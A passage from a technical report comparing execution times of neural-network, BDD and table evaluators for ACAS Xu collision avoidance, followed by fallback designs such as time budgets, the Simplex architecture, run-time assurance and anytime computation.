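| Desktop | BDD | 0.087 | 0.45 | 2,640 | 5,800 |
| BeagleBone Green | Network | 1.125 | 514 | 16,358 | 32 |
| BeagleBone Green | BDD | 3.125 | 7.38 | 5,786 | 780 |
| BeagleBone X15 | Network | 0.487 | 71.6 | 5,267 | 74 |
| BeagleBone X15 | BDD | 1.626 | 2.86 | 1,064 | 370 |
| RISC-V board | Network | 0.500 | 279 | 4,574 | 16 |
| RISC-V board | BDD | 3.000 | 5.40 | 404 | 75 |
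| Kria KR260 | Network | 0.090 | 199 | 1,400 | 7 |
| Kria KR260 | BDD | 1.690 | 3.14 | 188 | 60 |
| ZCU102 FPGA | BDD | 1.200 | 1.41 | 2.18 | 1.5 |

The network's mean execution time was 3.5 times the BDD's on the desktop and 25 to 70 times the BDD's on the boards. The maximum times differed less, by factors ranging from 1.1 on the desktop to 11 on the RISC-V board.

The original table was surprisingly slow, with a mean time of 123 microseconds. Reading a value from main memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while reading one from a solid-state drive takes roughly 100. The program therefore probably fetched parts of the table from disk during the test. If so, the result is of little use for estimating the speed of a table that is already in memory.

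The comparison with the network is also uncertain because the study gives the BDD's times "per query", and a full decision can need four queries. If each timed run was a single query, the BDD would still make a four-query decision much faster than the network on the boards. On the desktop, four queries would take about 1.8 microseconds, slightly longer than the network's mean.

The network code also ran far slower than the hardware allows. The X15's processor needs only two to four microseconds for the arithmetic, depending on its clock speed, but the mean execution time was 72 microseconds. Well-optimised code could bring the network's execution time much closer to the BDD's on this board.

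### Network times that are too short

To finish a network's 13,000 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) in the desktop's minimum time of 9 nanoseconds, the processor would have to complete more than 1,400 per nanosecond, but a typical desktop core can complete about 64.

The minimum times reported for the boards are also too short. The processors run at up to about 1.5 gigahertz and complete at most about four MACs per cycle, so a network should take at least 2 microseconds, but the reported minimum times are between 0.09 and 1.125 microseconds. On every processor, the network's minimum was also below the BDD's, although the BDD makes at most 32 simple tests per query.

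Clock rounding cannot explain this. The minima and maxima on the RISC-V board are all multiples of 0.25 microseconds, which suggests that its clock advances in steps of that size, so rounding could change a time by at most a fraction of a microsecond.

The most likely explanation is that some calls returned without running the network, perhaps because the program rejected certain random states. This is an inference, as Boniol and colleagues do not discuss these minima. If it is correct, these calls lowered the network's means, and the BDD's advantage in mean time is larger than the table shows. Excluding these calls would hardly change the maxima.

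### Is the BDD more predictable?

Boniol and colleagues conclude that the BDD's execution times are lower and more stable than those of the alternatives. The BDD's times are indeed more stable when stability is measured by range. On the KR260, they varied by 186 microseconds and the network's by 1,400, and the BDD had the smaller range on the other processors too.

The order reverses for the ratio of maximum to mean execution time, which was higher for the BDD than for the network on every processor. On the KR260, the BDD's slowest run took 60 times as long as its average run, compared with 7 times for the network.

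The same delay gives the BDD a higher ratio than the network because the BDD's mean time is shorter. If an interruption of 1,000 microseconds hits one run of each program on the KR260, the BDD's run takes 1,003 microseconds, which is 320 times its mean. The network's run finishes later, at 1,199 microseconds, but that is only 6 times its mean. For a deadline or a control loop, the maximum and the range matter more than this ratio.

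The more serious problem is that we can probably learn little about either program from the maxima. The BDD's maxima on the boards were between 188 and 5,786 microseconds. Cache misses could explain only about 13 microseconds, so interruptions by the operating system are the most likely cause. The same BDD never took longer than 2.18 microseconds on the FPGA, which supports this explanation but does not prove it, because a circuit also differs from a processor in other ways.

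The measured times are therefore best read as response times. A WCET bound excludes such interruptions, as *Timing Analysis Methodology* notes, so a correct bound for the BDD could be far below 188 microseconds.

Interruptions also make the maxima hard to compare, because a slower program gives them more time to occur. The ten million network runs on the KR260 took 33 minutes, while the BDD runs took 31 seconds. A system task that runs every ten minutes would almost certainly have interrupted the network test, but probably not the BDD test. The BDD's maximum may therefore be lower partly because its test was shorter.

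In flight, the BDD has the advantage of being less exposed to interruptions. It needs the processor for 3 microseconds in each second, so it is less likely to be interrupted than an evaluator that needs 199. But an interruption delays both by the same amount.

The study gives no percentiles, so the number of slow runs is unknown, but the means limit how many there can be. On the desktop, at most about one BDD run in 2,700 can have taken a millisecond or longer, because more would raise the mean above 0.45 microseconds. The number of such runs could be anywhere from one to about 3,700. The maxima are observations in Wilhelm and colleagues' sense, and a longer test could exceed them.

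### The FPGA result

Execution times on the FPGA were the most regular in the study, varying by less than a microsecond. Part of this variation probably arises because some paths through the BDD are shorter than others.

However, the circuit contained only one of the five BDDs and already used more than 70 percent of the chip's block memory. If the others need memory in proportion to their compiled size, all five would need about three times as much as the chip has. The designers would then need a larger chip or external memory, and external memory could make the timing less regular.

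Boniol and colleagues did not run a network on the FPGA, so their result does not show that a BDD is the better choice there. By the calculation in the section on accelerators, a dataflow circuit with one multiplier per neuron would take about 1.5 microseconds for every input, plus the time to send the input and read the output. At 16 bits per weight, all 45 networks need about 1.2 megabytes, which would fit in the chip's 4 megabytes of block memory. On this hardware, a network might match the BDD's speed and vary less in execution time.

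### Comparison with the one-second interval

The longest execution time in the study, 16.4 milliseconds for the network on the BeagleBone Green, is 1.6 percent of the one-second interval between advisories. The BDD's longest time, 5.8 milliseconds on the same board, is 0.6 percent of that interval.

Two aircraft flying head-on at top speed come 39 feet closer in 16.4 milliseconds and 14 feet closer in 5.8. These distances are small compared with the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. Sheikhi and Bak propose testing the system with much longer delays between a command and the aircraft's response, up to 250 milliseconds.

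All the versions, including the original table, were fast enough in these tests for a system that needs only one evaluation per second. Accuracy and memory are then better reasons than speed to choose between them.

Speed matters more when ACAS Xu has to handle many intruders and several position samples for each. On the BeagleBone Green, 300 network evaluations would take 154 milliseconds on average. Reserving the observed maximum for each evaluation would require 4.9 seconds. That is far too pessimistic if the long times come from occasional interruptions, but the published figures do not allow a tighter estimate.

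### Decisions without scores

The BDD could not replace those 300 evaluations. It stores no scores, so it can handle only a single intruder, as Boniol and colleagues acknowledge.

The missing scores can also change the result with one intruder, because the system averages them over several samples of the intruder's position. Suppose one sample has a weight of 60 percent and gives flying straight a score of 0 and turning left a score of 1, where lower is better. The other sample, with a weight of 40 percent, gives them scores of 100 and 1. The averages are 40 for flying straight and 1 for turning left, so the system should turn left. A BDD would return only "clear of conflict" for the first sample and "left" for the second, and a weighted vote would wrongly choose "clear of conflict".

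Boniol and colleagues suggest making room for scores by separately handling large areas where the advisory is constant. A short check before the BDD would detect, for example, states that are clearly free of conflict. The BDD's output for those states would no longer matter, so software could choose whatever output makes the diagram smallest. The space saved might offset some of the roughly 15 extra bits that the scores require, but nobody has yet shown that it would be enough.

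### A controller for which the tree could not be built

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, describe a case where a network was the more practical choice. Model predictive control selects each command by predicting the plant's behaviour over a number of future steps, called the horizon. This normally means solving an optimisation problem in every cycle. For linear plants, engineers can solve the problem in advance. The solution divides the possible states into regions, each with a simple formula for the command.

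During operation, the controller must find the region that contains the current state. A binary search tree can do this quickly by testing at each node which side of a boundary the state is on. But with the software Karg and Lucia used, building such a tree was intractable for horizons of three steps or more. For shorter horizons, the tree reduced memory use by about a quarter.

They trained small networks to imitate the exact controllers of two simulated plants. One consists of two masses connected by springs, and the other is a pendulum balanced on a cart. The networks also ran on a low-cost microcontroller with 32 kilobytes of working memory.

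| | Masses | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon (steps) | 7 | 10 |
| Regions | 2,317 | 1,638 |
| Memory for the exact controller | 692 kB | 445 kB |
| Memory for the network's weights | 1.9 kB | 4.8 kB |
| Time for one network evaluation | 1.6 ms | 3.8 ms |
| Control period | 500 ms | 100 ms |
| Increase in time to reach the target | 1.5% | 3.8% |

The networks need 210 and 550 MACs, so each MAC took about 7 microseconds. The arithmetic is slow because the microcontroller has no floating-point hardware. Karg and Lucia give one time for each network and no maximum, but both times are short compared with the control periods.

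A search tree would probably have been faster if the software could have built one. A perfectly balanced tree for 2,317 regions needs 12 tests. With four state variables, each test takes four MACs, so finding the region and calculating the command would take about 52 MACs, a quarter as many as the network needs. Real trees are often less balanced. Karg and Lucia mention other methods that build approximate or shortened trees.

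The network also only approximates the exact controller. Karg and Lucia tested it on 40,000 simulated runs per plant and identified a restricted set of safe starting states. With more than 99.9 percent confidence, at least 98.5 percent of runs from these states should stay within their limits for the masses, and at least 97.0 percent for the pendulum. The exact controller satisfies the limits by design, as long as the plant behaves like the model.

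### Networks converted into equivalent trees

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) show in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* how to convert a network into a decision tree that gives the same output for every input. Their method is for networks that use ReLU and choose one of several actions.

Once the set of neurons that output zero is fixed, the network computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action. The tree therefore tests, one neuron at a time, whether the output is zero, and then compares the actions' sums. The algorithm leaves out any test whose result follows from the earlier ones.

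In a small example from the paper, the network has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron and three actions. If x₁ is at most 0, the hidden neuron outputs zero and the network chooses action 1. If x₁ is greater than 0, the network chooses action 1 when x₁ is at most 0.001 and action 3 when x₁ is larger. The equivalent tree has only two tests and three leaves.

The trees made proving properties of the controllers up to 21 times faster for a car that has to climb a hill, and up to twice as fast for a pole balanced on a cart. But Chang and colleagues intend the trees for verification and keep the networks for operation. The time to evaluate a tree increased with the number of layers in the original network.

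The tree's size would be the main obstacle for ACAS Xu. Each path would test at most 300 neurons, and each test would compute a weighted sum of five inputs, so a path would need at most about 1,500 MACs plus a few comparisons. That is little more than a tenth of the network's 13,000 MACs. However, the theoretical limit on the tree's size is on the order of 10⁴⁰ nodes. The actual tree could be much smaller, but there is no guarantee that it would fit into any computer's memory.

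### How to make the comparison fair

A fair test would time the same task for every evaluator, from the positions and speeds of the aircraft to the final advisory. The BDD's time would include converting the inputs to grid positions and making up to four queries, and the network's would include scaling the inputs and selecting the best score. The test should also include a table that stores only advisories and a fast network implementation trained on the current tables. A separate test with several intruders would compare only evaluators that provide scores.

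According to De Albuquerque Silva, network code on aircraft must preserve the trained model's behaviour, allow a tight WCET bound and use the hardware efficiently. The same requirements could apply to all the evaluators, with behaviour measured by agreement with the table.

The programs should run without an operating system on a processor that an analysis tool supports, so that engineers can compare measured times with bounds for the same chip. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran their networks without an operating system but had to calculate the bounds for a different processor. The chips on the KR260 and the ZCU102 could avoid this problem because, besides their main cores, they contain Cortex-R5 cores, which belong to a family that the commercial tool aiT covers.

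The comparison needs two sets of inputs. The first should contain states from realistic encounters, so that the mean is meaningful. The second should test the worst case, with states chosen to follow the BDD's longest paths and to slow down the network's arithmetic. Each set should be timed with the cache warm, with it empty and with it full of another program's modified data, and with other cores using the memory heavily.

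The test program should check every output to catch calls that skip the network. It should also time an empty call to measure the timing overhead. Alternating between the evaluators would expose them to the same background events. If they run separately, the tests should last equally long. On the KR260, the BDD would need about 630 million runs to match the duration of the network test. Publishing the full distribution of times would show how often slow runs occur.

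Repeating the test under Linux would then show how much time the operating system adds and whether giving the evaluator its own core removes the longest delays. On the FPGA, the test should compare a complete set of networks with all five BDDs.

Engineers could tell which program has the lower WCET without tight bounds for both. A network's WCET cannot be lower than its longest measured time, so a BDD with a proved bound below that time must have the lower WCET. On a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, the network's arithmetic alone takes at least 39,000 cycles. The BDD makes at most 128 tests, so it would have the lower WCET if a tool could prove that each test takes at most 300 cycles and converting the inputs takes at most 600.

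## Time limits with a fallback

An evaluator that is fast on average but has no useful WCET bound can still work in a system with hard deadlines if it has a time budget and a fallback, which is a simpler evaluator with a WCET bound. If the first evaluator hasn't returned a result when the budget runs out, the system switches to the fallback. This budget protects the evaluator's own deadline, unlike the mixed-criticality budgets described earlier, which protect other tasks.

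### The budget condition

In the slowest possible cycle, the main evaluator uses its whole budget without finishing, the system detects this and switches, and the fallback then takes as long as it ever can. The answer is therefore always on time if

budget + detection and switching time + fallback WCET ≤ deadline.

This condition can be checked without knowing the main evaluator's WCET. With a budget of 6 milliseconds, 0.2 milliseconds for detection and switching, and a fallback that needs at most 2 milliseconds, the total is at most 8.2 milliseconds, which meets a 10-millisecond deadline with 1.8 milliseconds to spare. The largest budget that meets this deadline is 10 − 0.2 − 2 = 7.8 milliseconds.

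All these times are wall-clock times. If other tasks can interrupt the fallback, the calculation must use its worst-case response time instead of its WCET. Reading the sensors and sending the command also use part of the 10 milliseconds. If the main evaluator keeps running on another core after its budget expires, it can slow the fallback by competing for shared memory, so the fallback's bound must allow for this.

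The time budget determines how often the fallback acts. In an invented example, a loop runs the main evaluator 100 times a second. 1 run in 100 takes longer than 4 milliseconds, and each millisecond added to the budget beyond that makes overruns ten times rarer.

| Budget (ms) | Longest total (ms) | Runs cut off | Fallback acts about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 6.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 second |
| 5.0 | 7.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 seconds |
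| 6.0 | 8.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 seconds |
| 7.0 | 9.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 17 minutes |
| 7.8 | 10.0 | 1 in 630,000 | 1.8 hours |

If the engineer misjudges how often slow runs occur, the fallback will act more or less often than planned, but the system will still meet its deadline. Measured execution times are therefore good enough for the main evaluator.

A faster fallback allows a larger budget. If the fallback needed only 1 millisecond, the budget could rise to 8.8 milliseconds, and a tenth as many runs would be cut off as at 7.8. The designer can also run the fallback on its own core in every cycle, so its answer is ready before the budget expires. The budget can then be as long as 9.8 milliseconds, but the fallback runs even when the system does not need it.

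### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The system runs the fast program under a timer and lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. If it finishes in time, a single pass through the list checks whether the items are in order. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the items. The final result is always correct, and the longest total time is the timer setting plus the time for the check plus the slow program's WCET.

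Simplex, an architecture that Sha described in 2001, checks the state of the plant instead of the control command, because a command is harder to check than a sorted list. It combines a high-performance controller, which may contain errors, with a simple, carefully verified one. The high-performance controller normally runs the plant, and the simple one takes over if the plant approaches a state from which it could no longer recover.

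In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo explains where to switch to the simple controller. The plant has physical and safety limits, such as a maximum engine speed. Switching only when the plant reaches a limit would be too late, just as a driver cannot avoid a wall by braking right in front of it. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region inside the limits. From any state in this region, the simple controller can bring the plant back to its target without crossing a limit.

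The simple controller has to be safe, but it can be slower or less efficient than the complex one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller runs within its time limits, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the designers have assumed.

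### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes its use in unmanned aircraft for functions that developers have not built to the usual aviation standards, including functions based on machine learning. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor watches the aircraft or the unassured function, and a switch selects either that function or a recovery function.

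The standard distinguishes between outer bounds, which the system must never cross, and an inner threshold at which the monitor switches. The distance between the two must leave enough time for the whole recovery, including detecting the problem, selecting and starting a recovery function, switching to it and bringing the system back. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The main text sets no limits in milliseconds, but it requires the recovery function's output to be available at the moment of selection.

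One of the standard's examples is a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. The unassured function is the human pilot, who flies normally until a crash is imminent. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft away from the terrain and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force uses such a system on F-16 fighters.

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) explains the reasoning of the group that revised the standard. At every operating point, there must be at least one monitor that can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation at that point. The monitor, switch and recovery functions need the same level of assurance that the unassured function would otherwise have needed. If that function is safety-critical, they therefore still need strict timing evidence,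 but they are much simpler programs than the function they protect against.

### A pendulum with a neural network

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built such a system to balance a motor-driven pendulum upright (*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, 2026). The high-performance controller, a small neural network with 128 hidden neurons, runs under Linux on three cores of a ZCU102 board. The fourth core runs the monitor and a simple linear controller under a real-time operating system. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines, keeps the two operating systems apart.

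Every 4 milliseconds, the control task sends the pendulum's state to the network and reads back the command. Over 10,000 samples, this round trip took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest finished only 24 microseconds before the end of the period, and the true worst case may be longer. If the samples are independent, they show with 95 percent confidence that at most about 3 round trips in 10,000 take longer than the period. At 250 cycles a second, that could still mean a late command every 13 seconds on average.

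The design allows for late commands. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks whether a new command has arrived and whether the pendulum is still recoverable. For the second check, it calculates xᵀPx, where x contains the two angles and their speeds, and P is a fixed matrix. States with a value below 1 lie inside an ellipsoid from which the linear controller should be able to recover. This calculation never took more than 0.4 microseconds. The longest times for it and four other steps on the safe side, including reading the sensors, add up to about 13 microseconds.

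In one experiment, a push drove the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control. The monitor switched to the linear controller, which steadied the pendulum, and then switched back. Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover with sudden obstacles and excessive speed commands. They did not report a test with a deliberately late command, so the experiments give more direct evidence for the checks on the plant's state than for the check on timing.

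### Anytime computation

Anytime algorithms need no separate fallback because they can return a usable answer at almost any moment. They quickly find a first answer and then keep improving it. When time runs out, the system uses the best answer so far. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in the late 1980s.

An anytime algorithm needs time bounds only for its first answer and its stopping procedure. If the first answer takes at most 2 milliseconds and stopping takes at most 0.2, a deadline of 10 milliseconds leaves at least 7.8 milliseconds for improvements. When time runs out, the algorithm returns its last complete answer, whereas an ordinary evaluator that hasn't finished by the same deadline has no answer to return.

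The program has to store its last complete answer separately while it works on the next one, so that stopping never leaves a half-written result. If it checks the clock only between steps, the stopping time must include the longest step.

A neural network with an early exit can work this way. In the earlier example of an ACAS Xu network with an exit after its third hidden layer, the early answer takes 5,500 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) and the final one takes 13,250. The system could use the early answer whenever the final one is late.

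However, more time does not always produce a better answer. A network's early exit might advise a left turn and its final layer a right turn, so a change in timing could change the advice. A controller that solves an optimisation problem in every cycle may compute commands that violate the plant's limits before it reaches a valid one. Designers have to choose an algorithm whose intermediate answers are all safe to use, or keep a separate fallback.

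### A network with stored pieces of the table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) use a fallback for wrong advisories rather than late ones. Their system uses a neural network wherever they have checked it against the ACAS Xu tables, and stored pieces of the tables everywhere else.

New networks were first trained on every table entry and tested on the same entries. Developers normally avoid testing a network on its training data because the network can memorise that data, but here the aim was to copy the table as closely as possible.

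Next, they divided the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it matches the table's advisory for at least one corner. In 87 percent of the boxes, the table's advisory is the same at all corners, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box to pass.

DeepPoly, a verification tool, took about 15 minutes to check the boxes. It calculates a range that contains all the network's possible outputs but may be too wide, so it can prove that a box passes but not that it fails. Exact tools then took 48 to 63 hours to check the boxes DeepPoly left undecided.

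In flight, a module checks whether the current state lies in a failed box. If it does, the system reads the advisory from the stored part of the table. Otherwise, it runs the network. Based on the storage figures, about 40,600 of the 304,000 boxes (13 percent) failed for the original networks, compared with only about 170 for a retrained network of the same shape.

These results cover only one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder. Damour and colleagues consider this the worst case "most of the time". Covering all speeds would require about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. Boniol and colleagues object that the stored fragments cancel part of the memory savings and complicate the system.

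The system chooses a branch before running either one, so their times do not add up as they do with a time budget. If q is the share of decisions that use the table, then

mean = check + (1 − q) × network mean + q × table mean,

WCET ≤ check bound + the larger of the network's and the table's WCET bounds.

Damour and colleagues left tests on an embedded board for later, but the desktop times from Boniol and colleagues show the effect of a fallback. The network took 1.58 microseconds on average and the full table took 123. If the table answers 170 decisions in 304,000, or about one in 1,800, the mean is 1.65 microseconds plus the time for the check, which is close to the network's own average. The table would still determine the worst case, because its longest measured time was 7,964 microseconds, compared with 3,010 for the network.

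Small fragments would fit in main memory, which would avoid the disk reads that probably slowed the full table. A lookup would take well under a microsecond once the program knows the position. The network would then be both the common branch and the slowest one. The check also needs an efficient search. With 40,600 failed boxes in a sorted list, a binary search needs about 16 comparisons, while checking the boxes one by one could take longer than running the network.

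This design does not protect against a network that finishes late. The stored fragments cover only the failed boxes, so the system has nothing to look up if the network is late anywhere else. A time limit would require a fallback that covers every state, such as the binary decision diagrams.

### Objections to switching

A fallback helps only if it is still safe when the system switches to it. In collision avoidance, "clear of conflict" would be a simple default, but dangerous whenever the aircraft needs to turn. Shortly before a collision, there may be no manoeuvre that prevents it. Supporters of Simplex argue that the monitor should switch earlier, while the fallback can still succeed. Switching earlier makes the system more cautious, and if the recovery region is small, the fallback will often take over from a controller that was working well.

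Calculating the region can also be difficult. Nesti and colleagues tested the edge of their ellipsoid in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5 percent, and found no unrecoverable states, but they acknowledge that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. They also say the monitor should check the predicted next state, because one bad command could push the pendulum out of the region before the next check. They omitted this prediction step because time and computing resources were limited and their ellipsoid was conservative, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

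The monitor needs its own WCET bound because its execution time is part of the budget condition. The execution time of a fixed formula such as xᵀPx is easy to bound. Reachability analysis, which computes all the states the plant could reach next, is more precise but may take too long for a fast control loop. The rover also keeps moving during any delay. Its sensor provides a new reading every 100 milliseconds, so at its top speed of 3 metres a second the rover can travel 30 centimetres before the monitor detects an obstacle, and it then needs further distance to brake.

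Frequent switching can disturb the plant. Alternating between two controllers can make the plant unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, as with the varying delays discussed earlier. ASTM tells designers to prevent frequent switching and requires them to rule out harmful jumps in the output.

A common remedy is to use separate thresholds for leaving the main evaluator and returning to it. Nesti and colleagues' system switches to the linear controller when the pendulum's value reaches 1, but returns to the network only when the value falls below 0.1. For late answers, the system could wait for several on-time results in a row before using the main evaluator again. The rover's monitor is stricter and requires a human operator to acknowledge an emergency stop before the network can drive again.
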